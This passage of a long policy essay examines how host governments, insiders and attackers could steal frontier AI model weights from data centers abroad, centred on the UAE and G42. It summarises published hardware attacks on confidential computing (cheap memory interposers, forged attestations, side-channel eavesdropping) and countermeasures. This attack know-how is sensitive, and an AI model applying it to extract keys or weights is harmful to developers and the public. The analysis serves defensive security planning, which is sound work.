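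An engineer in Singapore or Malaysia who holds a key could have to choose between obeying their employer and obeying a prosecutor. A developer can prevent this by not giving keys to local engineers. A Chinese developer renting there also risks a search on behalf of the United States, because police can sometimes search premises at another government's request.

### Permits, power, guards and visas

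A host also controls most of what a data center needs to function. This control rarely yields the weights directly, but it gives the host ways to get into the building and to pressure the developer.

In March 2026, something struck an Amazon data center in the UAE during Iran's attacks. According to Amazon's account, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, the fire department shut off power to the facility and its generators, and Amazon was still waiting for permission to restore it. Any fire department would have done the same, but the incident shows that backup generators don't free a site from the host's control, because an official can order them off too. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that some operators now build their own substations. These protect against grid failures, but a government could still order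 them shut off.

If the keys are held outside the host country, a power outage doesn't give the host the weights, but it does let the host influence when the machines restart. During a restart, the developer sends keys to the site while technicians are in the halls making repairs. A careful developer would treat an unexplained power cut as a possible attack and inspect the machines before releasing any keys.

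Inspectors for fire, building and electrical safety have legitimate reasons to enter, and a host can make a permit conditional on another entrance or a detailed plan of the building. A state that licenses security guards can influence who gets the job. The guards rely on cameras, alarms and electronic locks. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people aren't thinking about the simpler systems that keep a data center running, including cooling, fire suppression and access control. A foreign spy would have to hack these systems, while a host may be able to get access by asking the companies that maintain them.

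A host government can use visas to control who works at the site. If it rejects the developer's own security auditors, or takes four months to process their applications, the work falls to people it has chosen or can influence more easily. (The section on local staff covers how governments coerce individual employees.) Staff who do get visas may have their devices searched or copied when they travel. RAND says that states often gain access to travelers' devices at airports "under the guise of a security inspection", and cites reports that officials believed someone copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during a trip to China in 2007. A visiting engineer's laptop should therefore contain nothing that could give access to the systems holding the weights.

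### Covert entry with official cover

A foreign service that wants someone inside a protected building has to invent a reason for them to be there, which can take years. RAND cites a Yahoo News account of the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, in which the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz.

A host government can get its people into a data center without using front companies. It can send a genuine inspector to check an actual wiring fault, along with a technician from its intelligence service. It can also tell the guards to cooperate and collect the camera footage afterward. A Lawfare article about American and Chinese companies that share data centers points out that someone with physical access can plant a spying device nearby or alter the hardware, without needing a complex hack.

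Drives stolen on such a visit would still be useless without the keys, but the visitor could also attach a device to a running machine or to the links between machines. Depending on the hardware protections, the device might capture the weights after the machine has decrypted them, or the key as it arrives. Of all the host's options, this is the one a developer should worry about most, because it targets the readable copy while the machines keep working, and the developer may never learn that it happened.

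Being the host also changes where a government falls in RAND's ranking of attackers. RAND's scores for evading physical access controls rise steeply from criminals to the strongest states, but they apply to outsiders. A government with mediocre hackers could be as good as a top-tier service at getting into buildings in its own capital. If it lacked the skill to extract anything from the chips, it could let in a more advanced state with the skill and equipment. Together they could steal the weights more easily than either could alone.

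Konstantin Pilz, who studies AI computing infrastructure, told Transformer that the United States would have more limited intelligence capabilities abroad to investigate and prevent theft. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the export rule of July 14, which moved the UAE into the same favored category as longstanding NATO allies, may make weights there harder to protect because the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf.

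### Open seizure

Governments sometimes send soldiers into data centers. RAND notes that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed troops to break into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted.

Keeping the decryption keys outside the host country helps most against an armed seizure, because the developer sees the soldiers, or at least loses contact with the site, and stops releasing keys. If it has also set the machines to shut down when someone forces a door, the decrypted weights disappear from memory within minutes. The government then has the chips, but it can't decrypt the weights stored on the drives.

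An automatic shutdown could fail to protect the weights in two ways. Soldiers might arrive with specialists who know how to keep the machines running and access the memory, which would take preparation and probably an earlier covert visit. Or the developer might have turned the shutdown off because false alarms at a one-gigawatt site cost a great deal. A developer is more likely to keep it on if someone in the home state requires it.

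### When the operator answers to the security chief

The discussion so far assumes that the government and the operator are separate. An intelligence service that wants to enter a commercial data center normally has to approach a company, which may object, hire lawyers or quietly warn its customer. This friction protects the customer, but there may be much less of it at G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the campus where OpenAI's cluster is being built.

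Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs and controls G42 and is the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He could therefore request access as a government official and grant it as the head of the company.

Microsoft tried to limit this by contract. According to Semafor reporting cited by CSIS, the deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. US Defense Department contractors reportedly audit the sites that Microsoft operates. The contract terms bind G42 as a company but not the national security adviser when he acts for the government, although an audit might reveal what he had done.

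Suspicion of G42 comes mostly from its dealings with China. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that the Chinese company Huawei had supplied G42's technology infrastructure and that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut its Chinese ties (Fortune, 2023). In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, presented the House with a letter alleging that G42 had "active relationships" with Huawei and the Beijing Genomics Institute, both on US blacklists. G42 replied that it operated within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries" and that any innuendo to the contrary was "unfounded and irresponsible", according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2024).

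By then G42 had promised to change, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said it could not work with both sides. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024). CSIS found it odd that China, which has retaliated against other countries for similar steps, did not publicly complain about G42 removing Chinese equipment. CSIS thought this might suggest a quiet agreement, but Beijing may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a major trading partner.

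The Jerusalem Post reported in July 2026 that the CIA had sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to the UAE in 2023 to assess G42, and that the mission focused partly on Sheikh Tahnoun. In a partisan document written to criticize the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee said that Xiao once ran a social media app that "American intelligence agencies identified as a spy tool" for the Emirati government.

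The most serious allegation came from the Financial Times. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the story, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. This is the closest public parallel to the fear that a host would pass model weights to a rival, because a firm run by a host's security chief allegedly passed something valuable to the home state's main rival. But the allegation rests on anonymous sources, it isn't clear whether G42 knew how the technology would be used, and nobody has alleged that G42 took it from a customer's data center.

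Just Security cites reports that the Emiratis have promised to turn G42 into an American company, mostly owned by Americans. This would give the US government more oversight, and American directors would have reason to refuse a request from Abu Dhabi. The site would still be on Emirati land, though, with Emirati police, inspectors and power lines.

### What a host stands to lose

One objection is that no sensible host would do any of this. A host as dependent on American technology as the UAE would risk its supply of chips and models and the confidence of every other company considering a site there. It would also gain little, since it can already use the models legally. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison says the Abu Dhabi cluster, once finished, will have enough capacity to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models.

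The threat of punishment is a good deterrent to open seizure, which the whole world would notice. It is a weaker deterrent to quiet copying, because the host may be unlikely to get caught. Copying the weights leaves nothing missing, and the home state has few investigators in the host country.

Being caught may also hurt a host less than the argument assumes. Microsoft invested in G42 five years after the 2019 DarkMatter hacking scandal, although G42 had reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter. The Commerce Department gave the UAE nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips in 2026, although American intelligence had the missile report in 2022. Just Security reports that earlier chip approvals followed the purchase by the UAE's national security adviser of a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.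 A host with connections like that could reasonably expect some leniency. But American pressure did get G42 to sell investments and scrap equipment at considerable cost, so threats to withhold technology have worked on the UAE before.

The threat of a cutoff also deters theft least in a crisis, when the developer most needs protection. While relations are good, a host has legal access to the models and little reason to steal them. If it comes to expect that the home state will cut it off anyway, its own copy of the weights becomes valuable as insurance, and the threat does less to deter it from stealing one. Chips the host has already received make this worse, because it could run a stolen model on them for years.

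An agency of the host government might also act without the economic ministers knowing, or an officer might sell access to another country. This could happen in the UAE even if its leaders are sincere about protecting American technology, and the American government has had the same problem with its own spies.

A host government with a lot to lose seems unlikely to seize a site and somewhat unlikely to steal model weights from it. If the theft of a model would be a disaster, its developer shouldn't count on the host not to steal it.

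### War at the site

Some dangers to a foreign site come from the host's enemies. On March 1, 2026, Iran began hitting data centers in the Gulf in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression did more damage. Verdict reported a second disruption in Bahrain later that month.

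The ceasefire collapsed in July. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), though Just Security also wrote that missiles had hit Amazon sites there again. In mid-September, Amazon's cloud division announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. The whole Bahrain region was also in effect offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Cloud companies normally survive the loss of a site by switching to another nearby, but this failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

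The strikes caused loss of service, which is different from theft. A missile that destroys a drive doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights on it. The strikes matter for weight theft because of what happens to the weights, and to the people guarding them, in the weeks after an attack.

When Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, most recovered by restoring backups or copying out whatever they could still reach. A developer whose foreign site only serves a finished model doesn't need to do this, because it has the same weights at home and can withhold the keys and abandon the foreign copy. A developer that trains abroad is in a worse position, because the newest checkpoint may exist only at the site under attack. It then has to rush a very valuable file to whichever site has room, and a less protected copy is one of the easier things for a spy to find. It could avoid the rush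 by sending checkpoints home throughout training, but sending them over the cables has its own risks.

Staff also leave a site in an emergency. Amazon said it was putting the safety of its personnel first and working closely with local authorities. Once foreign engineers have gone home, the police and fire service may be the only people at the building, and the cameras and alarms may have no power. Every barrier meant to make a covert visit difficult or noticeable is then weaker, and the visitors have a credible reason to be there.

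Damaged hardware can sit in that condition for a long time. More than six months passed between the first strikes and Amazon's announcement that some of the data was beyond restoring. Even if Amazon cannot restore data for its customers, someone who takes a drive out of the rubble may still be able to read it. RAND warns that even in peacetime, attackers can easily exploit storage devices that companies throw away without wiping or shredding them. Encryption solves most of this problem, provided that the key was never on the drive. Without encryption, the developer would have to send people into a war zone to count and destroy every drive, or trust the host to do it.

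Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus, which was to cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. Four of them said it will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, electronic jamming and some underground construction, and may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The first phase, which includes OpenAI's cluster, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened it and included a map. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

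Spreading data centers across several sites makes sense as a defense against missiles, but it makes theft somewhat easier. Each site needs a full copy of the weights to answer users' questions, so six sites mean six buildings to guard, six sets of staff and new links between them. If each site had, for example, an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing the weights to an intruder, the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 11 percent. The extra sites add to the risk from criminals and foreign spies, but hardly to the risk from the host, which needs only one site and could already reach the first. A developer can avoid much of the added risk by keeping its best model at one or two sites and running older models at the rest.

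Hardening data centers against attack could raise or lower the risk of weight theft. A data center inside a mountain has few entrances, which makes it harder for an outside spy to get in. But interceptors and jammers need crews, who would presumably belong to the Emirati military or work closely with it. The UAE would then have soldiers permanently stationed at or beside the data centers, with a legitimate reason to be there. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

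The war may also keep some weights out of the region. A Just Security article estimated the effect of a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. Under these assumptions, which the article calls relatively conservative, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

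## Whether the hardware can keep weights secret from whoever holds the building

Even if the keys stay at home, the weights are still readable in the memory of the machines abroad. Confidential computing is supposed to hide them from whoever runs those machines. If it also hid them from whoever holds the building, a host government's inspectors and technicians would find little worth taking, and the location of a data center would matter much less. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that it protects weights fairly well against administrators and hackers but poorly against someone who can open the server.

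### One serving session, step by step

Some chips can set aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The operating system can't read the TEE's memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and the chip can send a signed attestation of the code it has loaded. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to serve a model this way. The weights must be decrypted for use because computing directly on encrypted numbers isn't yet practical for frontier models.

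With Nvidia's current accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, a session goes roughly like this:

1. **Storage.** The encrypted weight file is on the site's drives. The developer has to be sure that nobody has left an unencrypted backup somewhere.
2. **Attestation.** The server's general-purpose processor, or CPU, starts a TEE and signs a report of the code inside it, using a key that Intel or AMD vouches for. The accelerator signs a report too, with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia burned into it at the factory. Nothing is readable yet, but everything that follows depends on nobody having extracted those signing keys.
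3. **Key release.** The CPU's report contains a fresh public key. The developer's server in the home state checks the report, encrypts the weight file's key so that only that TEE can open it, and sends it over. From here on the developer relies on the program inside the TEE, because a flawed or doctored one could send the weights out.
4. **Decryption.** The TEE decrypts the weights. They are now readable inside the CPU, which encrypts whatever it writes to the server's memory modules. The software then encrypts the weights again for the trip to the accelerators.
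5. **Use.** The accelerators decrypt the weights and multiply with them for as long as the site serves the model, which could be weeks. The developer is trusting the chip's packaging and Nvidia's firmware.
6. **Erasure.** When the work ends, a security processor on the accelerator wipes the memory and deletes the session keys. The developer is trusting the firmware again.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves its memory and the links between accelerators unencrypted, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

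Outsiders can only partly check how well Nvidia's hardware protects weights. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. They found that the system encrypts the bulk data but leaves some metadata unencrypted, such as parts of the command queue, from which an attacker would learn little about the weights. But Nvidia keeps much of the software and firmware closed, so the researchers couldn't tell how well the system protects some of the most important transfers, including those that carry model weights.

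Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that the developer can store the key with the cloud provider, on its own server, or inside the TEE. They read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the TEE, because a key that never leaves the chip can't leak from a server or an administrator's account. At a foreign site, this conflicts with the advice to keep keys at home, since the developer can't withhold a key that was created in the host country. The developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by splitting the key, so that decryption needs one part made inside the TEE and another sent from home.

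### The attacker the designers left out

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, describes a design that assumes the company running the servers may try to read customers' data through software but won't tamper with the chips or the wiring. The assumption about hardware is sensible for an ordinary cloud, where the provider would gain little from attacking its own machines. It is wrong for a site where an American company runs the software but the host country's security service can enter the building.

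AMD isn't unusual. Thiergart and colleagues write in their draft SL5 standard that commercial threat models (the lists of attackers a product is supposed to stop) exclude physical attacks. Gu and colleagues likewise treat opening an accelerator's package as out of scope.

In 2025, academic teams showed that a physical attack can be cheap. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's CPU and its memory modules.

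- **Battering RAM** came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The board cost less than 50 euros and gave the team access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven. It also defeated the firmware fixes that followed the team's earlier BadRAM attack, as the abstract of TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) notes.
- **WireTap** came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the boards in the two projects at $50 to $1,000.
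- **TEE.fail** followed weeks later, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, and worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server CPUs encrypt memory. The same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory traffic can spot repeats and work back to a secret. Chuang and colleagues say an older Intel design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, which is far more useful for AI.

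Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false reports for software running without protection. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from administrators. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads outside any TEE, by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own.

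None of these teams stole a frontier model, but their results undermine the developer's best protection against court orders and armed seizure, which is keeping the weight key at home. A host that could forge attestations could request the key from the developer's server, and the server would send it. The host could then decrypt the weights, because anyone with access to the drives can copy the encrypted file. Keeping keys at home therefore protects the weights only if the developer can trust attestations from machines in the host's territory.

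Intel and AMD told customers that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM. Intel pointed to an extra memory encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to guard their machines. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has also indicated it can't fix the encryption in existing CPUs with an update.

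Chipmakers have been open about this limit, but it's easy to miss in their advertising. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page promotes the technology as "Enabling Frontier Model Builders to Securely Scale Across Global Infrastructure." A developer planning a Gulf site could take that to mean the technology protects weights from the landlord.

Some attacks don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone. A developer can respond by refusing to release keys to that generation, but attestation is still only as reliable as the weakest processor on the approved list.

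### Proving which building a machine is in

After the 2025 attacks, researchers and companies turned to checking where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization managing a set of servers sign a certificate for each CPU's unique identifier. Before releasing a key, the key holder checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certificate. The check takes about five milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel has a similar scheme, and AMD offers one to cloud providers. Sakurai doesn't think waiting for hardware fixes is realistic in 2026.

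These schemes are meant to stop an outsider who compromises a server in a private workshop and passes it off as one in a guarded data center. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. At a foreign site, the certificate would correctly confirm the server's location, but the host could still enter the building.

It would still make the host's job harder. The host couldn't buy a server, extract its keys at leisure and present it as one of the developer's. It would have to attack a certified machine at the site, which would probably mean shutting the machine down to fit the board. The developer could revoke the certificate of any server that went offline without explanation, and restore it only after its own staff had inspected the machine. A site with thousands of servers could easily spare one for a week. But a power cut to a whole hall would take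 every server in it offline at once, and a developer under pressure to restore service might not inspect them all.

### Listening to the chips

A side channel is information that leaks from a machine through its power use, radio emissions or timing. A chip uses slightly different amounts of power depending on the numbers it handles. An eavesdropper who knows the inputs can guess several values for a weight, predict the power use each would cause, and see which prediction best fits thousands or millions of recordings.

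Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, did this to an Nvidia accelerator for small devices, using a probe held close to the chip while it ran a neural network of only two layers. They then ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an Nvidia gaming card and picked up signals related to its weights from a meter away, through glass. To narrow down a single weight, they needed two million recordings and had to assume they already knew its seven neighbors. They describe the distant attack as not yet practical.

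In November 2026, three of the same researchers and some new colleagues published a more skeptical result in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). They simulated an eavesdropper with noise-free recordings, which no real attacker has. Copying an 8-layer network to its original accuracy took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 recordings weren't enough, and the computing alone cost more than $5,000. The number of recordings needed seemed to grow exponentially with depth.

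Realistic noise made the attack much less effective. With 12.24 million recordings, the simulated attacker correctly recovered about a third of another network's first layer and less than 2 percent of its second. By comparison, the six-year-old GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Recovering weights by eavesdropping is hard partly because of the way neural networks compute. Inputs to the deeper layers vary less, so the eavesdropper has less to compare, and rounding makes different weights produce identical sums. A thief might settle for an approximate copy, which Qaiss and colleagues found far easier to get. Even a few recovered layers reduced the data needed to train an imitation. Still, nobody has come close to extracting a frontier model this way.

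Encryption keys are much easier to extract than weights. In the same simulations, an attacker needed fewer than ten noise-free recordings to recover a key for AES, the standard encryption method, but more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even simple networks. A key a few dozen bytes long can unlock the whole weight file. A host skilled at side-channel attacks would therefore do better to target the key, as the TEE.fail team did using a different method. Developers should give the strongest protection to the parts of the machine that handle keys.

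### Why time favors the host

Averaging reduces random noise only slowly. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, an eavesdropper needs roughly a hundred times as many recordings as if the two were equal. At ten recordings a second, collecting two million would take a little over two days, and 12 million would take two weeks. An intruder with one night of access could not collect either number, but a device hidden in a rack for a year could collect about 315 million. The host could also learn some of the inputs by sending the model questions as a paying customer.

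Long possession also helps an attacker who wants to read the accelerator's memory directly. That memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for a cheap interposer. Gu and colleagues think that opening the package is difficult and would probably ruin the chip. A thief with only one chance would be foolish to try, but a host can practice on spare chips, ruin a few dozen, and blame ordinary hardware failures.

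The thief would also need several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of one B200 accelerator as 183 gigabytes, so a model of 1.56 terabytes, the size of *Kimi K3*, would be spread over at least nine. The thief could take the pieces from different servers if the developer divides the model the same way on each one. Dividing it differently on each server would be an easy way to make this harder.

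The chips stay at the site for years, and their owner can't patch their circuits. If someone discovers an attack on those circuits in the third year, it works on every machine of that type there.

### What better hardware could do

The strongest argument for the operator view is that many of these weaknesses can be fixed. The 2025 attacks all went through the CPU and its memory modules. Thiergart and colleagues write that on Blackwell, the accelerator's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE. Gu and colleagues similarly concluded that on the H100, a breach of the protected virtual machine on the CPU effectively undermines the accelerator's protection too.

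The obvious improvement is to remove the need to trust the CPU. In one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the accelerator can get the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted data that it can't read. Thiergart and colleagues point to *Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, as evidence that this can work. It would block the cheap interposer attacks, so the host would have to attack the accelerator itself, which is much harder. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system instead puts 72 accelerators and 36 of Nvidia's own CPUs in a single protected group, so the developer still has to trust the CPUs.

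The automatic shutdown that protects weights from soldiers would also help against someone who secretly opens a rack. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that erase them when someone breaks the case. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the parts of the accelerator where data is unencrypted. But large data centers constantly replace failed parts, and every repair would trigger a shutdown, so operators might give technicians a way to bypass it that a spy could also use.

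For radio emissions, the draft calls for shielded rooms and for shielded racks around the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. It also calls for filtered power, so that the supply line doesn't leak information. The government name for this protection is TEMPEST. Horvath and colleagues agree that metal shielding would prevent distant listening, but they consider it harder to hide emissions from someone who can put a probe on the chip. Shielding therefore works best on a rack that the host can't open without being noticed.

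A developer can also make keys expire, so that each machine has to attest again every few hours. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key to get new files. It doesn't protect weights already in a running machine's memory, or a file the thief has already copied, which the old key will still open. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, so an unexpected request at any other time would get no answer.

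Monitoring can catch tampering that the software doesn't detect. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so searching a server's logs afterward won't reveal it. The developer should instead check each machine's record for events such as unexplained shutdowns, replaced memory modules or a camera failure during a repair.

Performance is no longer a strong reason to leave confidential computing off. Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai works in this field, measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 percent when serving models on Blackwell and 10 to 13 percent when training on eight accelerators. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent. They assumed the security works and measured only its effect on performance.

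With these measures in place, a mid-sized security service with a 50-euro circuit board and a cooperative technician would probably fail to steal weights from a shielded, alarmed rack whose accelerators don't rely on the CPU. A top-tier intelligence service working with the host's permission might still succeed. Buyers can't add most of these protections later. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the chips are being designed. The sites now under construction in the Gulf will therefore open with the protections vendors already sell.

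### A test that would settle it

None of the published experiments was a well-funded attack on a tamper-resistant, shielded rack of accelerators. Small university teams broke the protections on ordinary servers with tiny budgets, and others simulated attacks on small networks.

An independent test could do that. The testers might get the resources of RAND's OC4 attacker. They would also need a host's advantages, including spare accelerators to destroy, regular visits to a working rack under cover of maintenance, and control of the building's power. They should count a stolen key as a success and record whether the people monitoring from the home state noticed anything. Racks that stay sealed for their whole working life, discussed further in the section on the highest security levels, would be good candidates for this test.

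If the testers failed, the case for the operator view would be much stronger, at least for models that don't need to withstand the most capable states. SL5 would remain an open question, because an OC5 operation can spend 100 times as much. If the testers got the key within a few months without setting off an alarm, developers would have good reason to keep their most dangerous weights out of any building they don't control.

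The testers would need Nvidia to share its unpublished design documents, because a determined state might have stolen them. They would also have to repeat the test every year or so. The estimated price of watching a server's memory traffic fell from $170,000 to under $1,000 in about five years, and a rack installed in 2027 may still be running in 2032.

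## Local staff, contractors and neighbouring tenants

The cheap attacks on servers all required someone to open the machine, and people enter a data center every day to guard it, wire it, cool it and replace whatever breaks. Insiders are a risk in every country, so the effect of building abroad depends on whether a foreign site has more of them and whether they are easier to recruit or coerce.

### Who goes in

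| Group | Usual access | What a dishonest member could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | The whole site, before any weights arrive | No weights, but walls, cabling and anything they leave behind |
| Guards | Doors, cameras, visitor logs | Little directly, but they decide who else gets in and what the record shows |
| Electricians and cooling technicians | Plant rooms, and the halls when something fails | Time beside running machines, and control of the power |
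| Server technicians | The inside of the racks, daily | Drives, memory modules, accelerators |
| Network engineers | Switches and the points where cables enter | Data passing through, and the settings that decide where it goes |
| The developer's administrators | Accounts on the machines, often from another country | Possibly the weights themselves, without entering the building |

Most local staff, contractors and neighbouring tenants never have a login to the machines that hold the weights. Administrators do, but they can work from headquarters, so building abroad does little to change the risk they pose. It does add people who have no accounts but can touch the hardware.

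Server technicians matter most among these people because their job involves opening the machines. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that operators swap servers constantly and often use short-term local contractors to do it. A contractor on a three-week job can get as close to a rack as an employee of ten years, but the operator knows far less about the contractor.

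### Checking people in another country

An American developer hiring at home can check applicants' court records and past employers, and can recruit from the millions of Americans who already hold a government security clearance. The government generally grants clearances only to citizens, after investigating their finances, foreign contacts and past. A site in Texas can hire cleared people locally for its most sensitive jobs, but a site in Abu Dhabi would have to fly them in.

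To vet local hires, the developer has the candidate's own account, some references and perhaps a certificate from the host country's police. The certificate can help identify a thief with a criminal record, but not an officer of the host country's intelligence service, which can give its officer a clean record and a plausible career.

Foreign nationals make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population, so most of the guards, electricians and technicians at a site there will probably be migrants. A guard might have grown up in Nepal and worked in Qatar, and a technician might have come from India by way of Saudi Arabia. To check both properly, the developer would need records from four or five countries, and it would often be working through a recruitment agency whose own checks it can't see.

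More than one government may also have leverage over the same person. The host controls their residence permit, which usually depends on their job. Their home country's intelligence services can put pressure on their parents. Many low-paid migrants in the Gulf also borrow money to pay recruiters, and people in debt are cheaper to bribe. But a migrant has no particular loyalty to the Emirati security services, and a developer that brings in its own staff would hardly stand out in a country where most workers come from abroad.

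An officer of the host state can ask a foreign technician for a favor without offering money, and let them work out what a refusal would do to their visa, their spouse's visa and their children's schooling. The officer can pressure citizens through their relatives, business licenses and careers. Foreign intelligence services also use families this way against people in the developer's home state, for example an engineer in California whose parents live in China. That engineer can go to the FBI, but a technician under pressure from the Emirati security services has nobody local to report it to.

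A technician is better protected when the pressure comes from a third country. If a Chinese service tried to recruit someone in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati authorities would have good reason to stop it, and they know much more about who lives there than an American employer does. A developer could ask them to help vet its staff. This protection depends on the host's interests matching the developer's, which the allegations about G42 and Huawei put in some doubt.

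### The five tiers in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job comes to the weights and to critical infrastructure. Checks, monitoring and obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1; periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
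| SenL-3 | Deeper checks, repeated more often | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews; new checks every 13 months; intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86," a version of the long form on which applicants for a US security clearance list details such as past homes, jobs, relatives and foreign contacts. The private version relies on sources that a company can lawfully use.

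The strictest rules apply in what the draft calls Red Zones, the hardened areas that contain every system with a network path to protected material. Only SenL-5 staff may enter one unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site must log everything they do. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must also approve operations on the weights.

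These rules would require many staff at a large site. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays. If ten repair crews were working in the Red Zones at all times, each watched by two SenL-5 staff, the site would need about 100 people vetted to the level of a weight custodian. A developer that wanted to use Americans for this in Abu Dhabi would have to relocate them, and the host government would decide on their visas.

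Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances, but say it may not be enough. They leave open whether SL5 requires government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The American government could provide that help fairly easily at a domestic site. At a foreign site, it could vet the Americans but would need the host country's cooperation to investigate anyone else.

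The draft also leaves open how to screen people who aren't American citizens, or who work in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard, and whether a private company's certification of its own building means much. A foreign site would depend on both answers more than any other kind of site. The draft lets a site security manager certify a facility, but at a rented site abroad that manager might work for the landlord, which would then be certifying its own building.

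Companies may find it easier to monitor staff abroad. Thiergart and colleagues note that laws in California and Illinois may restrict such monitoring, and some host countries probably restrict it less.

### Insiders so far

Saudi officials recruited insiders at an American technology company without a building of their own to work from. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, they used a go-between and persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to look up private details of users who had criticized the Saudi government. According to the complaint, this happened between November 2014 and May 2015.

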